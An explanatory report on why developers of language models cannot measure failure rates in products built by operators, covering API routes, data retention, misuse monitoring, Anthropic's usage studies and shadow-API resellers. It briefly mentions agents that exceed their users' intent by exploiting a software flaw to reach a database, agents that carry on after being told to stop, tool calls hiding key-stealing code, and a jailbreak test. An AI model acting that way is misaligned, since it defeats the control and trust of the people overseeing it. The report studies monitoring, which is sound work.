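# Failure rates of language models in products built by API customers and other operators

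## How does a model reach people its developer never sees?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that generates a reply to the text it receives. The organisation that trains the model is its developer, or in EU law the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Most developers run their own chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.ai. Most also sell access to other organisations, which build the model into products under their own names, such as a bank's help desk or a tutoring app. These organisations are operators, and the people who use their products, whether customers or staff, are users. Users may not know which model they are using, and the developer rarely knows who the users are.

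This is a large part of the business. OpenAI (2025) counted 4 million programmers who had built something on its models, and 6 billion tokens a minute passing through its programming interface (a token is a word or a piece of one), alongside more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports that a year later the company claimed more than two million businesses, without separating firms that build products from firms whose staff use ChatGPT. Anthropic relies more on business customers than OpenAI does. Reuters, in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), put its 2025 revenue from customers who pay by use at about $3.8 billion, against $789 million from subscriptions. Revenue is only a rough guide to traffic, since prices differ.

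### Four routes to the public

Patients of a hypothetical pharmacy chain want to reorder their tablets without phoning the branch. A patient's simplest option is to open ChatGPT or Claude.ai and ask about the tablets there. This involves no operator, because the developer wrote the instructions, runs the model and receives the conversation.

The chain may instead want an assistant on its own website, which it can get most directly through the developer's API (application programming interface). The chain's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which return the model's reply. The developer runs the model, and the chain builds the rest of the product. The developer therefore receives the text of every request, though contracts and account settings limit how long it keeps that text and what it may do with it.

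A host is a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that offers developers' models to its own customers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs the models on its Amazon Bedrock service itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers the model, AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS's own team controls, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. For a few recent models, AWS does keep prompts and may have staff review them, because the developer requires review as a condition of access, but according to AWS's *Data retention* it still does not pass them on to the developer. Microsoft gives its customers the same assurance about the OpenAI models it runs on its cloud, Azure.

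The company that bills a customer for Claude is not always the one that runs it. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a second offering, in which Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts while AWS handles sign-in and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. On Microsoft's platform, Anthropic runs Claude under both hosting options, one of which uses Azure's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Two pharmacy chains could therefore both buy Claude through their Amazon accounts, with Anthropic processing patients' questions from only one of them.

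The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Some of that revenue comes from platforms that Anthropic runs itself, so the share from traffic it cannot see must be smaller than 48%, but the figure does not show how much smaller.

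Finally, the pharmacy chain could run a model without going through its developer. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. An expanded version of *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, charities and academics, describes the organisations that can stand between such a developer and a user. These are hubs that distribute the weights, adapters that retrain them for a particular field, and application developers that build the product. One of its examples is Meditron, a medical adaptation of Meta's Llama. If the pharmacy chain ran Meditron on its own servers, neither Meta nor the team that made Meditron would receive anything from the patient's conversation.

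### What a request contains

The simplest request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* contains the name of the model, a limit on the length of the reply, and a list of messages, each labeled as the user's or the model's. An operator can also add images, descriptions of tools, and a system field for standing instructions. The paying account identifies the operator, but nothing in the basic request identifies the person who typed the question or the kind of product they were using.

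By default, the API keeps no memory from one request to the next. If a patient asks a follow-up question, the chain's software has to resend the whole conversation with the new message at the end, so a ten-turn conversation arrives as ten overlapping requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". As an alternative, OpenAI can store a conversation under its own identifier or link a request to the previous reply, and Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation on its servers for a short time. If an operator doesn't use these features, the developer has to work out which of the overlapping requests form one session, meaning all the requests that belong to one conversation or one automated task.

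An operator can also write the model's side of the conversation. Anthropic lets customers insert earlier replies that Claude never produced, which is useful for showing the model the kind of answer they want. A transcript inside a request is therefore not proof of what the model wrote.

### What the operator adds

The pharmacy chain starts with the same model as every other customer. It can then change how the model behaves in four ways.

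The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The chain's prompt tells the assistant to discuss only prescriptions and branch services, answer from the leaflets, and refer questions about symptoms to a pharmacist. These instructions influence the model, but it may not follow them. Anthropic warns that a system prompt cannot guarantee even how a reply begins, and advises programmers to check the output in their own code.

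Retrieval means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the request. For each question, the chain's software searches several thousand patient leaflets and adds the best-matching passages, along with the patient's current prescriptions from the chain's records. The model has only this material and what it learned in training. If the search returns the leaflet for a different drug, the patient may get a wrong answer even though the model worked correctly.

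A tool is a function in the operator's software that the model can call. The operator describes the tool and the inputs it needs in the request. To call it, the model returns structured text naming the tool and the inputs, and the operator's software runs the function and sends back the result. The pharmacy chain has one tool, which places a refill order for a given prescription number, so a mistake by the assistant can lead to a patient getting the wrong prescription.

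Fine-tuning trains the model further on the operator's own examples and, unlike the other additions, changes the model's weights. On Azure, the customer uploads prompts paired with example answers and gets back a version that no other customer can use. Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on fine-tuned models but logs only whether each one can be deployed. The pharmacy chain launches without fine-tuning, though it might later train the model on its best pharmacists' replies.

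Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term downstream developer for anyone who modifies another organisation's model by fine-tuning it or by building software around it to extend what it can do. They argue that the original developer is unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification, and that the downstream developer may lack the access or information to find the risks in its own. Their paper is about regulating modifications and leaves out firms that use a model as it comes. A count of failures has to include those firms, because a company that adds only a paragraph of instructions still has its own users, who ask their own questions.

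### One patient's question

A patient writes, "I'm nearly out of ramipril. Can you order more, and can I take ibuprofen with it?" Ramipril is a blood pressure drug, and ibuprofen can interfere with it. The table shows what each party receives as the question passes through the chain's system.

| What happens | Patient | Pharmacy chain | Whoever runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient sends the question | Nothing yet | The question and the patient's account | Nothing yet |
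| The chain's software looks up the patient's prescriptions and searches the leaflets | Nothing yet | The prescriptions and a passage on painkillers | Nothing yet |
| The software sends a first request | Nothing yet | A copy, if it keeps one | System prompt, tool description, prescriptions, passage, question |
| The model returns a call to the ordering tool | Nothing yet | The call, with a prescription number | The call |
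| The software places the order and sends a second request | Nothing yet | The order record | The whole first request again, plus the call and its result |
| The model returns its answer | The answer | The answer | The answer |
| The patient collects the tablets, or rings to complain | The tablets | The collection record and any complaint | Nothing |

The last column belongs to the developer if the chain bought access through the API, to AWS if it uses Bedrock, and to the chain itself if it runs downloaded weights.

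Now suppose the patient's doctor halved the dose last week, but the chain's records still list the old strength. The model picks the prescription on file, the ordering system accepts it, and the reply reads well. Someone reading both requests in full would find nothing wrong. The patient may notice the error at the counter, or a pharmacist may catch it, but the branch probably won't report it any further. Whether the model is to blame is debatable, and most people would blame the records, but the assistant still ordered the wrong tablets.

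### Counting failures

A deployment is one product in use, including its version of the model, instructions, documents, tools, checks and users. Its failure rate is the share of conversations, actions or tasks that end in a particular kind of failure. The kind must be stated because the same assistant can have a low rate of wrong orders and a high rate of needless refusals. Some kinds are far easier to count than others. When Claude declines to respond, the API marks the reply as a refusal and includes the policy category behind it, but it has no such marker for a wrong strength of the drug ramipril.

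The rate also depends on the denominator, the number of uses that the failure count is divided by. Suppose that in one month the chain's assistant handles 20,000 conversations, which produce 50,000 requests and 5,000 orders, and the chain learns of three wrong orders. The rate is then 6 failures per 10,000 orders, 1.5 per 10,000 conversations, or 0.6 per 10,000 requests. All three figures are correct, though the first is ten times the last. A party that sees only the requests, and cannot group them into sessions, can calculate only the rate per request, which means the least to a patient.

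Before launch the chain has no real orders to count, so it tests. Suppose that it runs 300 trial refills and finds no mistakes. The true rate need not be zero, because a system that fails one time in 500 will usually get through 300 trials without a mistake. What the test does supply is an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated level of confidence, with what the test found. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% bound:

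(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At 5,000 orders a month, a 1% rate would mean 50 wrong orders. The chain would need 30,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

Those trials would also have to be independent and resemble what patients send. Three hundred rewordings of the same request are closer to one trial than to 300, and questions that staff make up tend to be tidier than the ones patients type on their phones. The bound also covers only the deployment that the chain tested. If the chain rewrites the system prompt, changes the leaflet search or moves to a newer snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model), then strictly speaking it has a new deployment that the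 300 clean trials did not test.

A model therefore has a separate rate for each kind of failure in each deployment. The rates a developer measures in its own chat product may be higher or lower than those in the pharmacy chain's product, or in a game that uses the same snapshot to voice its characters.

Someone needs to be able to estimate how often the model fails in the chain's product, but it is not obvious who. The chain has the orders and complaints, but it may have no one on staff who has ever designed a test. The developer employs people who do little besides design tests, but on some routes it receives none of the conversation. Who should be responsible for the estimate is a separate question, and the responsible party may be unable to make it alone.

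## What can a developer see of the traffic that operators send?

A developer sees the most when an operator buys access from it directly, because it then receives the text of every request. Whether its staff can still read that text a week later depends on what the developer stores, which developers and their business customers argued over in 2026. To measure how often the pharmacy chain's assistant fails, the developer would need that text and would also have to know which requests belong to one conversation, what the chain's software did with each reply, and what happened to the patient.

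### How long the text lasts

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API. The logs can contain prompts and replies, as well as information OpenAI derives from them, such as the output of classifiers that sort text into categories to find breaches of its rules. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

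Operators with confidential material can apply to OpenAI for zero data retention. If OpenAI approves, it does not store their prompts and replies after processing the request. A less strict setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps the text out of the logs but lets customers use features that depend on storage.

OpenAI still keeps some data from operators with zero retention. If an operator uses OpenAI's conversation storage, uploads files or fine-tunes a model, OpenAI may keep that material until the operator deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. It treats billing records and usage statistics as its own system data, separate from customer content, so it can know how many requests the pharmacy chain sent even when it can no longer read them.

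OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes safety systems that continue to screen traffic under zero retention. They assess each interaction separately and send OpenAI a limited signal when they detect a risk. This works for requests that are harmful on their face, but works badly when someone spreads an attack over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Someone doing legitimate work could ask either question.

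### The argument over thirty days

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, in June 2026, it announced that it would store all prompts and replies from them for 30 days, including those of business customers who were used to zero retention. The rule did not cover the latest version of Opus, another Anthropic model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

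Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company requires data logs. The most sophisticated misuse involves many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a check that examines one interaction and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stolen credentials are the hardest case, because each request made with a stolen key can look ordinary. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and that it could lose business if competitors did not follow, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

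Developers have good reason to keep text for some time, since they can't compare today's request with last week's if last week's has been deleted. The case for 30 days in particular is weaker. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out, Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time". The argument also didn't require Anthropic to store the text itself, and OpenAI based its alternative on that point.

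OpenAI announced the alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Customers with zero retention keep the text on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text but only the customer holds the encryption keys. When the systems find something, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns the category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff do not see the text unless the customer shares it, for instance in an appeal.

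Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the text in their own cloud account under their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, and the customer's staff review whatever is flagged. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Within three months Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position on who should hold the text, but it still wanted the text to be retained.

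Both systems have since reached customers. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article from the consultancy Convective, says OpenAI began its roll-out on 22 September, and OpenAI's documentation now lists the system as an option. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public beta in late November, but that support for Microsoft's platform is still to come. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers must still keep the text for 30 days, and Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, scans it in occasional 15-minute checks. Anthropic's September post had mentioned alerts only to the customer, but its head of safeguards for these models told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, without access to the related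 data.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who receives alerts | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default logs | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | The text and the classifiers' results |
| OpenAI's zero retention, with each interaction checked alone | Nobody at OpenAI after processing | OpenAI | The type of activity detected |
| Anthropic's June rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic | The text and the results of its monitoring |
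| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The operator | The operator in full, OpenAI in outline | Category and severity |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The operator's cloud account, for 30 days | The operator and Anthropic | That its software raised an alert, without the text |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with advance written notice. It may then store their text on its own infrastructure for automated review. Staff may read text that the classifiers flag only if OpenAI thinks this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

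Customers also have to take much on trust. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that no outsider could yet verify that the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper explaining the design, but this is still the company's own account. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents, software updates and whom to trust among the unsolved problems.

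Developers may see even less of this traffic in the future. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its models process them.

### Why alerts do not add up to a failure rate

Both companies designed these systems to detect misuse. Anthropic's check for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. If the pharmacy chain's assistant ordered three wrong refills in a month, the chain's security team would receive no alert, because ordering the wrong strength of ramipril is not misuse and neither the patient nor the assistant would have done anything that resembles an attack.

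Some of what the systems look for does count as model failure. Anthropic's monitoring covers agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. OpenAI mentions an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop. Even for these, a count of alerts is not a rate. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers: the share of alerts that turn out to be real (precision) and the share of real cases that set off an alert (recall). Then:

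failure rate = (alerts × precision) ÷ (recall × total conversations)

Suppose an operator has a million conversations and 50 alerts, and its staff confirm 40 of them. If the alert system catches 80% of real cases, there were 50 failures, or 0.5 per 10,000 conversations. If it catches 10%, the same alerts would mean there were 400 failures, or 4 per 10,000.

The operator can work out precision by investigating its alerts, but the developer needs the operator to report the results. Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to examine a random sample of the conversations that set off no alert. By the rule of three, the sample would need 30,000 conversations with no missed cases to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations without an alert is a missed case. An operator that stores its own text could examine such a sample in the 30 days before it deletes the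 text, but a bank that already has a new queue of security alerts to investigate is unlikely to do so.

The same machinery could in principle measure failures. A grading program could run over a random sample inside the operator's storage and send back only the sample size and the number of failures. For some customers who no longer have zero retention, OpenAI already keeps a sample of requests, along with flagged ones, for automated review. A random sample can give a failure rate, unlike flagged conversations alone, but OpenAI describes the purpose as safety review. Any such program could also detect only failures that show in the text.

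### A million actions without their sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that a developer with access to the text of its API traffic can measure more than misuse. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API. Claude read each call with the system prompt and the conversation so far, scored the risk and the agent's independence from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the calls themselves, but they checked the method against internal data where possible.

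They studied single calls because they had no reliable way to join requests into sessions. Joining them is easier in a simple chat, where each request repeats the ones before it. It is much harder when an operator's software shortens a long history to save money, or when one agent hands parts of a job to others that start with fresh instructions.

Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

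These figures overstate human supervision in some cases and understate it in others, and the study offers no way to tell which error is larger. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it decided that no person was involved, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. For example, a request can contain a user's message only because the operator's software sends it to the model for moderation. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement, but that bound can hold only for people who leave some trace in the request. If a pharmacist checks every order after the assistant has placed it, Anthropic can't see this, and it acknowledges that people may be reviewing the work of an agent that looks autonomous.

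The sampling also overrepresents long tasks. If a coding agent needs 99 tool calls to finish one job and the pharmacy assistant needs one to place a refill, a sample of calls will contain about 99 from the coding agent for every one from the pharmacy assistant, although each has completed one task. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves uses that only a few customers have out of the published results, so a risky but unusual product would probably not appear in them.

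A developer cannot convert a rate per action into a rate per task without knowing which actions belong to the same session. For example, Anthropic's figure of 0.8% irreversible actions is compatible with very different rates per session. Assuming for simplicity that every session contains 50 actions, 40% of sessions contain an irreversible action if none contains more than one (50 × 0.8%). If the irreversible actions all fall in sessions made up entirely of such actions, only 0.8% of sessions contain any. The same would be true of a failure rate per action.

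Anthropic also could not separate real actions from simulated ones. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests. The group of calls with the highest risk score, 6.0, involved hiding code that steals access keys inside what looked like ordinary programming work. Anthropic would probably be including operators' own safety exercises if it counted those calls as failures, but it might discard a real theft if it excluded them all.

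The study also analysed Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming product, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. In the median turn, Claude worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, though these reasons too come from Claude's own classification. Interruptions are a rough measure of how often things go wrong, but they can be counted against a known number of turns. A later report by Anthropic draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Anthropic cannot count either sessions or people for the products that operators build.

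### Before the request and after the reply

The developer cannot see what the operator's software does before it sends a request or after it receives the reply, unless the text of a request contains some trace of it.

This can make a product look worse than it is. The pharmacy chain might block any reply that mentions changing a dose and show the patient a phone number instead. If the developer has kept the text, it has a record of a bad answer that no patient read. Anthropic likewise notes that some safeguards may exist outside the context it can observe.

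Seeing only the traffic can also make a product look better than it is. When the leaflet search returns the wrong drug, the developer sees an answer that is faithful to the leaflet, and would notice the mistake only by comparing the leaflet with the patient's question. If a dose in the pharmacy chain's records is out of date, nothing in the traffic shows the error.

The developer is even less able to see what happens to the patient, who collects the tablets, or complains about them, at the branch. If the patient returns to the chat and says the tablets are wrong, the developer may receive that message, but it then has to connect the complaint with an order from the previous week. This is the same problem of joining requests, now across two conversations.

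Operators could tell the developer about failures. OpenAI invites customers to share information when they want to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or help investigate abuse. These situations all arise from suspected misuse, so they do not cover an error such as a wrong refill.

### Traffic that goes another way

All of this applies only when the developer runs the model, which it does not do on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's study of tool calls drew on its own public API, so the 998,481 calls could not have included the pharmacy chain's refill orders if the chain had bought Claude through Bedrock.

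The new monitoring does not change this much. Help Net Security reports that for customers on Bedrock and on Google's cloud, the host runs Anthropic's safeguards and all data stays within the host's environment. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert, but does not distinguish between these platforms and Anthropic's own, so it is unclear whether alerts on Bedrock reach Anthropic. Like a developer that sells directly, the host may hold the text but does not learn what the pharmacist did with the order.

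Some operators get models from neither the developer nor an official host. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers restrict access. A search of code published with academic papers found 17 such services in use across 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

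When a reseller passes requests on to the real model, the developer sees only the reseller's account, with the traffic of many unrelated products mixed together. The developer sees none of the traffic if the reseller secretly substitutes another model, but users may still blame the developer for the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested for substitution at three popular services by sending prompts whose answers help to identify a model. They checked 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a model). Eleven did not match the model they advertised, and the answers from another three differed substantially from the official ones.

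The effect on failure rates can be large. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. However, when the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, the resellers' version gave less harmful answers than the official one, scoring about 0.67 against 0.90 on a scale where higher means more harmful. An operator that tests its product through a reseller may therefore be testing a different model. Resellers also often change their source without telling customers clearly. Zhang and colleagues found these services through academic code, so their results do not show how many commercial products use one.

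No one can observe all the traffic to a model with published weights from a central point. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. This claim has some credibility because the framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also write that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a later fix reaches only the operators who choose to install it.

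Neither the developer of an open-weight model nor outside researchers can draw a random sample of how people use it. A hub that distributes the weights can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or every patient of a pharmacy chain. A cloud company that runs the model for its customers can observe only its own share of the traffic. Open weights do make testing easier, since outside researchers can examine the model almost as closely as its developer can.

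## How does operators' traffic differ from the developer's own?

Operators send Claude more coding and office work, and fewer personal questions, than people do on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product. They also more often hand over a whole task in a single request. The main published comparison is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic samples Claude use on Claude.ai and through the API. Anthropic set up the Index to study jobs and productivity, so it records what people ask for and only roughly whether they get it.

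### How Anthropic draws and sorts its samples

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They drew a million conversations at random from one week of Claude.ai use in August 2025, and a million API records from the same month. The API records came from customers who together accounted for about half of API usage. Anthropic repeated this for one week in November 2025 and another in February 2026, and has since begun sampling continuously.

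A record on Claude.ai is a whole conversation, while a record from the API is one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. The API samples therefore give extra weight to long conversations, just as Anthropic's sample of tool calls gave extra weight to long tasks.

Anthropic has Claude sort the records by answering a set of questions about each one, and staff see only totals and descriptions of groups. The questions include which task the record matches in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do, and how the user and the model divide the work. Anthropic counts a record as automation if the user hands Claude a task to complete with little discussion, or just sends back feedback as Claude works. It counts a record as augmentation if the user is learning something, refining a piece of work with Claude, or asking Claude to check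 their own work.

A patient's request to translate a leaflet into Polish would count as automation, while a request to explain what the leaflet means would count as augmentation. A person may still read the output of an automated task, as the patient presumably will with the translation.

### Automated use

In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automated use, against 49% of Claude.ai conversations. Differences in the kinds of task explain little of this gap. Appel and colleagues found that automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, but in only 47% on Claude.ai.

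The table shows the series for three samples. The November figures come from Anthropic's January 2026 report, and most of the February figures come from its March 2026 report. PPC Land, a trade site for online advertisers, reports that augmented use made up 53% of Claude.ai use in February, which leaves at most 47% for automation.

| Sample | Automated use, Claude.ai | Automated use, API | Share of ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | Share of ten most common tasks, API | Personal use, Claude.ai |
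|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% | 23% | 28% | Not measured |
| November 2025 | 45% | About 75% | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| February 2026 | At most 47% | Fell sharply | 19% | 33% | 42% |

Small changes in this table may come from the classifier. Anthropic sorted the August sample with Claude Sonnet 4, and when it sorted the same conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7, automated use on Claude.ai came out at 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is as large as the whole fall from August to November, and Anthropic also changed the classifier between those two samples. Anthropic describes such effects as modest, which is fair for the gap of around 30 points between Claude.ai and the API, but less so for changes from one report to the next.

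The February fall in API automation is harder to interpret, and it is weak evidence that operators had begun to involve people more. Anthropic reports that automation "decreased sharply" while augmentation rose only slightly. If both statements are right, the share of records that fit neither pattern must have grown considerably. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in classification. That is its own interpretation, but Anthropic's account of its coding traffic makes it plausible. By February, Claude Code had become a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and the Index labels each as a separate task. A call from the middle of such a job may fit neither pattern because it may contain neither a recognisable instruction from a person nor any discussion with one.

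A more basic problem for the comparison is that a large part of what the Index counts as API traffic comes from Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product, not an operator's.

### What people ask for

Coding is the most common use in both channels. In November, computing and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API records and 34% of Claude.ai conversations. Fixing errors in software, the most common single task, accounted for one in ten API records and 6% of Claude.ai conversations. Office and administrative work had risen to 13% of API records. The specific uses Anthropic identified included writing sales emails, processing invoices and sorting messages into categories. Between November and February, the shares of API traffic from automated sales work and automated trading each at least doubled.

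In August, teaching and study made up about 12% of Claude.ai conversations but 4% of API records. Conversations in which people seek advice on health or personal matters are also more common on Claude.ai, though they are a small part of the total.

When Claude classified usage by purpose rather than task, it labeled 74% of API records in November as work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. Another 35% of the Claude.ai conversations were personal and 19% were coursework. By February, the personal share on Claude.ai had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday and partly because more casual users had signed up.

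The mix of uses on Claude.ai also changes over the week. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people moved from business letters and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. These figures cover both ordinary chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. A developer that measured failures on its own product only on weekdays would get a skewed picture even of its own users.

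### The same task, delegated further

The June report also compares chat and Cowork with Claude Code. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much it had been left to decide for itself, and sorted conversations by what they produced, such as a script, a blog post or a translation. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared.

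About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, and the other two-thirds because they delegate more of the same tasks. Blog posts are the clearest example, because people make similar requests in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

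Claude Code users' choice of stronger models does not fully explain the difference. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the cheaper line, the difference was still 0.26 points. Some of that may be due to who chooses a programming tool, since Anthropic did not assign users to products at random.

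All of these products belong to Anthropic, so the finding is not direct evidence about operators. But if even two products from one company differ this much on the same kind of task, it is hard to assume that an operator's users treat the model as Claude.ai users do. The scale also doesn't measure failures, though someone who supplies one prompt and publishes the result has fewer chances to catch a mistake than someone who goes through 13 rounds.

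### The nearest thing to a failure rate

For the November sample, Anthropic also asked Claude whether each task had succeeded. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, but only 49% of API records. These figures don't support the conclusion that Claude fails half the time in operators' products.

Some of the gap probably comes from counting single requests instead of whole tasks. If an agent needs twenty requests to repair a program, the record of the seventh shows an unfinished job, and Claude may mark it as unsuccessful even if that step was correct. Another cause, Anthropic suggests, is that people on Claude.ai can clarify and correct until they get what they want. Both explanations may be true, and the published data cannot distinguish their effects.

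Harder tasks do not explain the API's lower success rate, at least if length is a guide to difficulty. Claude estimated that the average API task would take a person 1.7 hours alone, compared with 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for those of five hours or more, and the decline was slower on Claude.ai. The API's shorter tasks should therefore have given it the higher success rate.

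Customers also choose what to send. People who learn that Claude does a certain job badly will stop asking for it, so the success rate covers only the jobs that people still think are worth trying. Anthropic expects this selection on both channels, with API customers choosing tasks that suit automation and Claude.ai users choosing tasks that benefit from several attempts.

Anthropic checked its Claude.ai classifiers against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations, which staff could read because the users had given feedback. For the API, it tested the classifier behind the success figure for operators' products on internal and synthetic data instead of operators' traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that neither set fully represents real traffic, and claims only that its measures point in the right direction.

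### What the Index leaves out

The API samples contain only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock. There is no reason to expect customers who buy through a cloud company to use Claude the same way as direct customers. For example, a large bank that already keeps its records with Amazon is more likely to buy through Bedrock than a two-person start-up is.

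Anthropic's privacy rules remove rare uses from the remaining data. Its system drops any category with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. The finer groups that Claude forms from the requests need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. The pharmacy chain could send 20,000 conversations a month and still not appear as its own group, because it is only one account.

The Claude.ai samples also exclude conversations that Anthropic's systems flagged as possible violations of its rules. That is sensible in a study of work, but a study of failures should include some of those conversations, including any in which Claude gave help it should have refused.

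Outside researchers have not been able to fill the gap for operators. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations per group. The pilot included no data from API customers, or from the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

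The appendix also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". It also found that Claude's descriptions of groups sometimes assume the worst, in part because Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. Such mistakes would matter more in a count of failures than in a count of coding tasks, because serious failures are rare and a few false alarms in every thousand conversations could outnumber them.

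### Why a similar mix of tasks would not be enough

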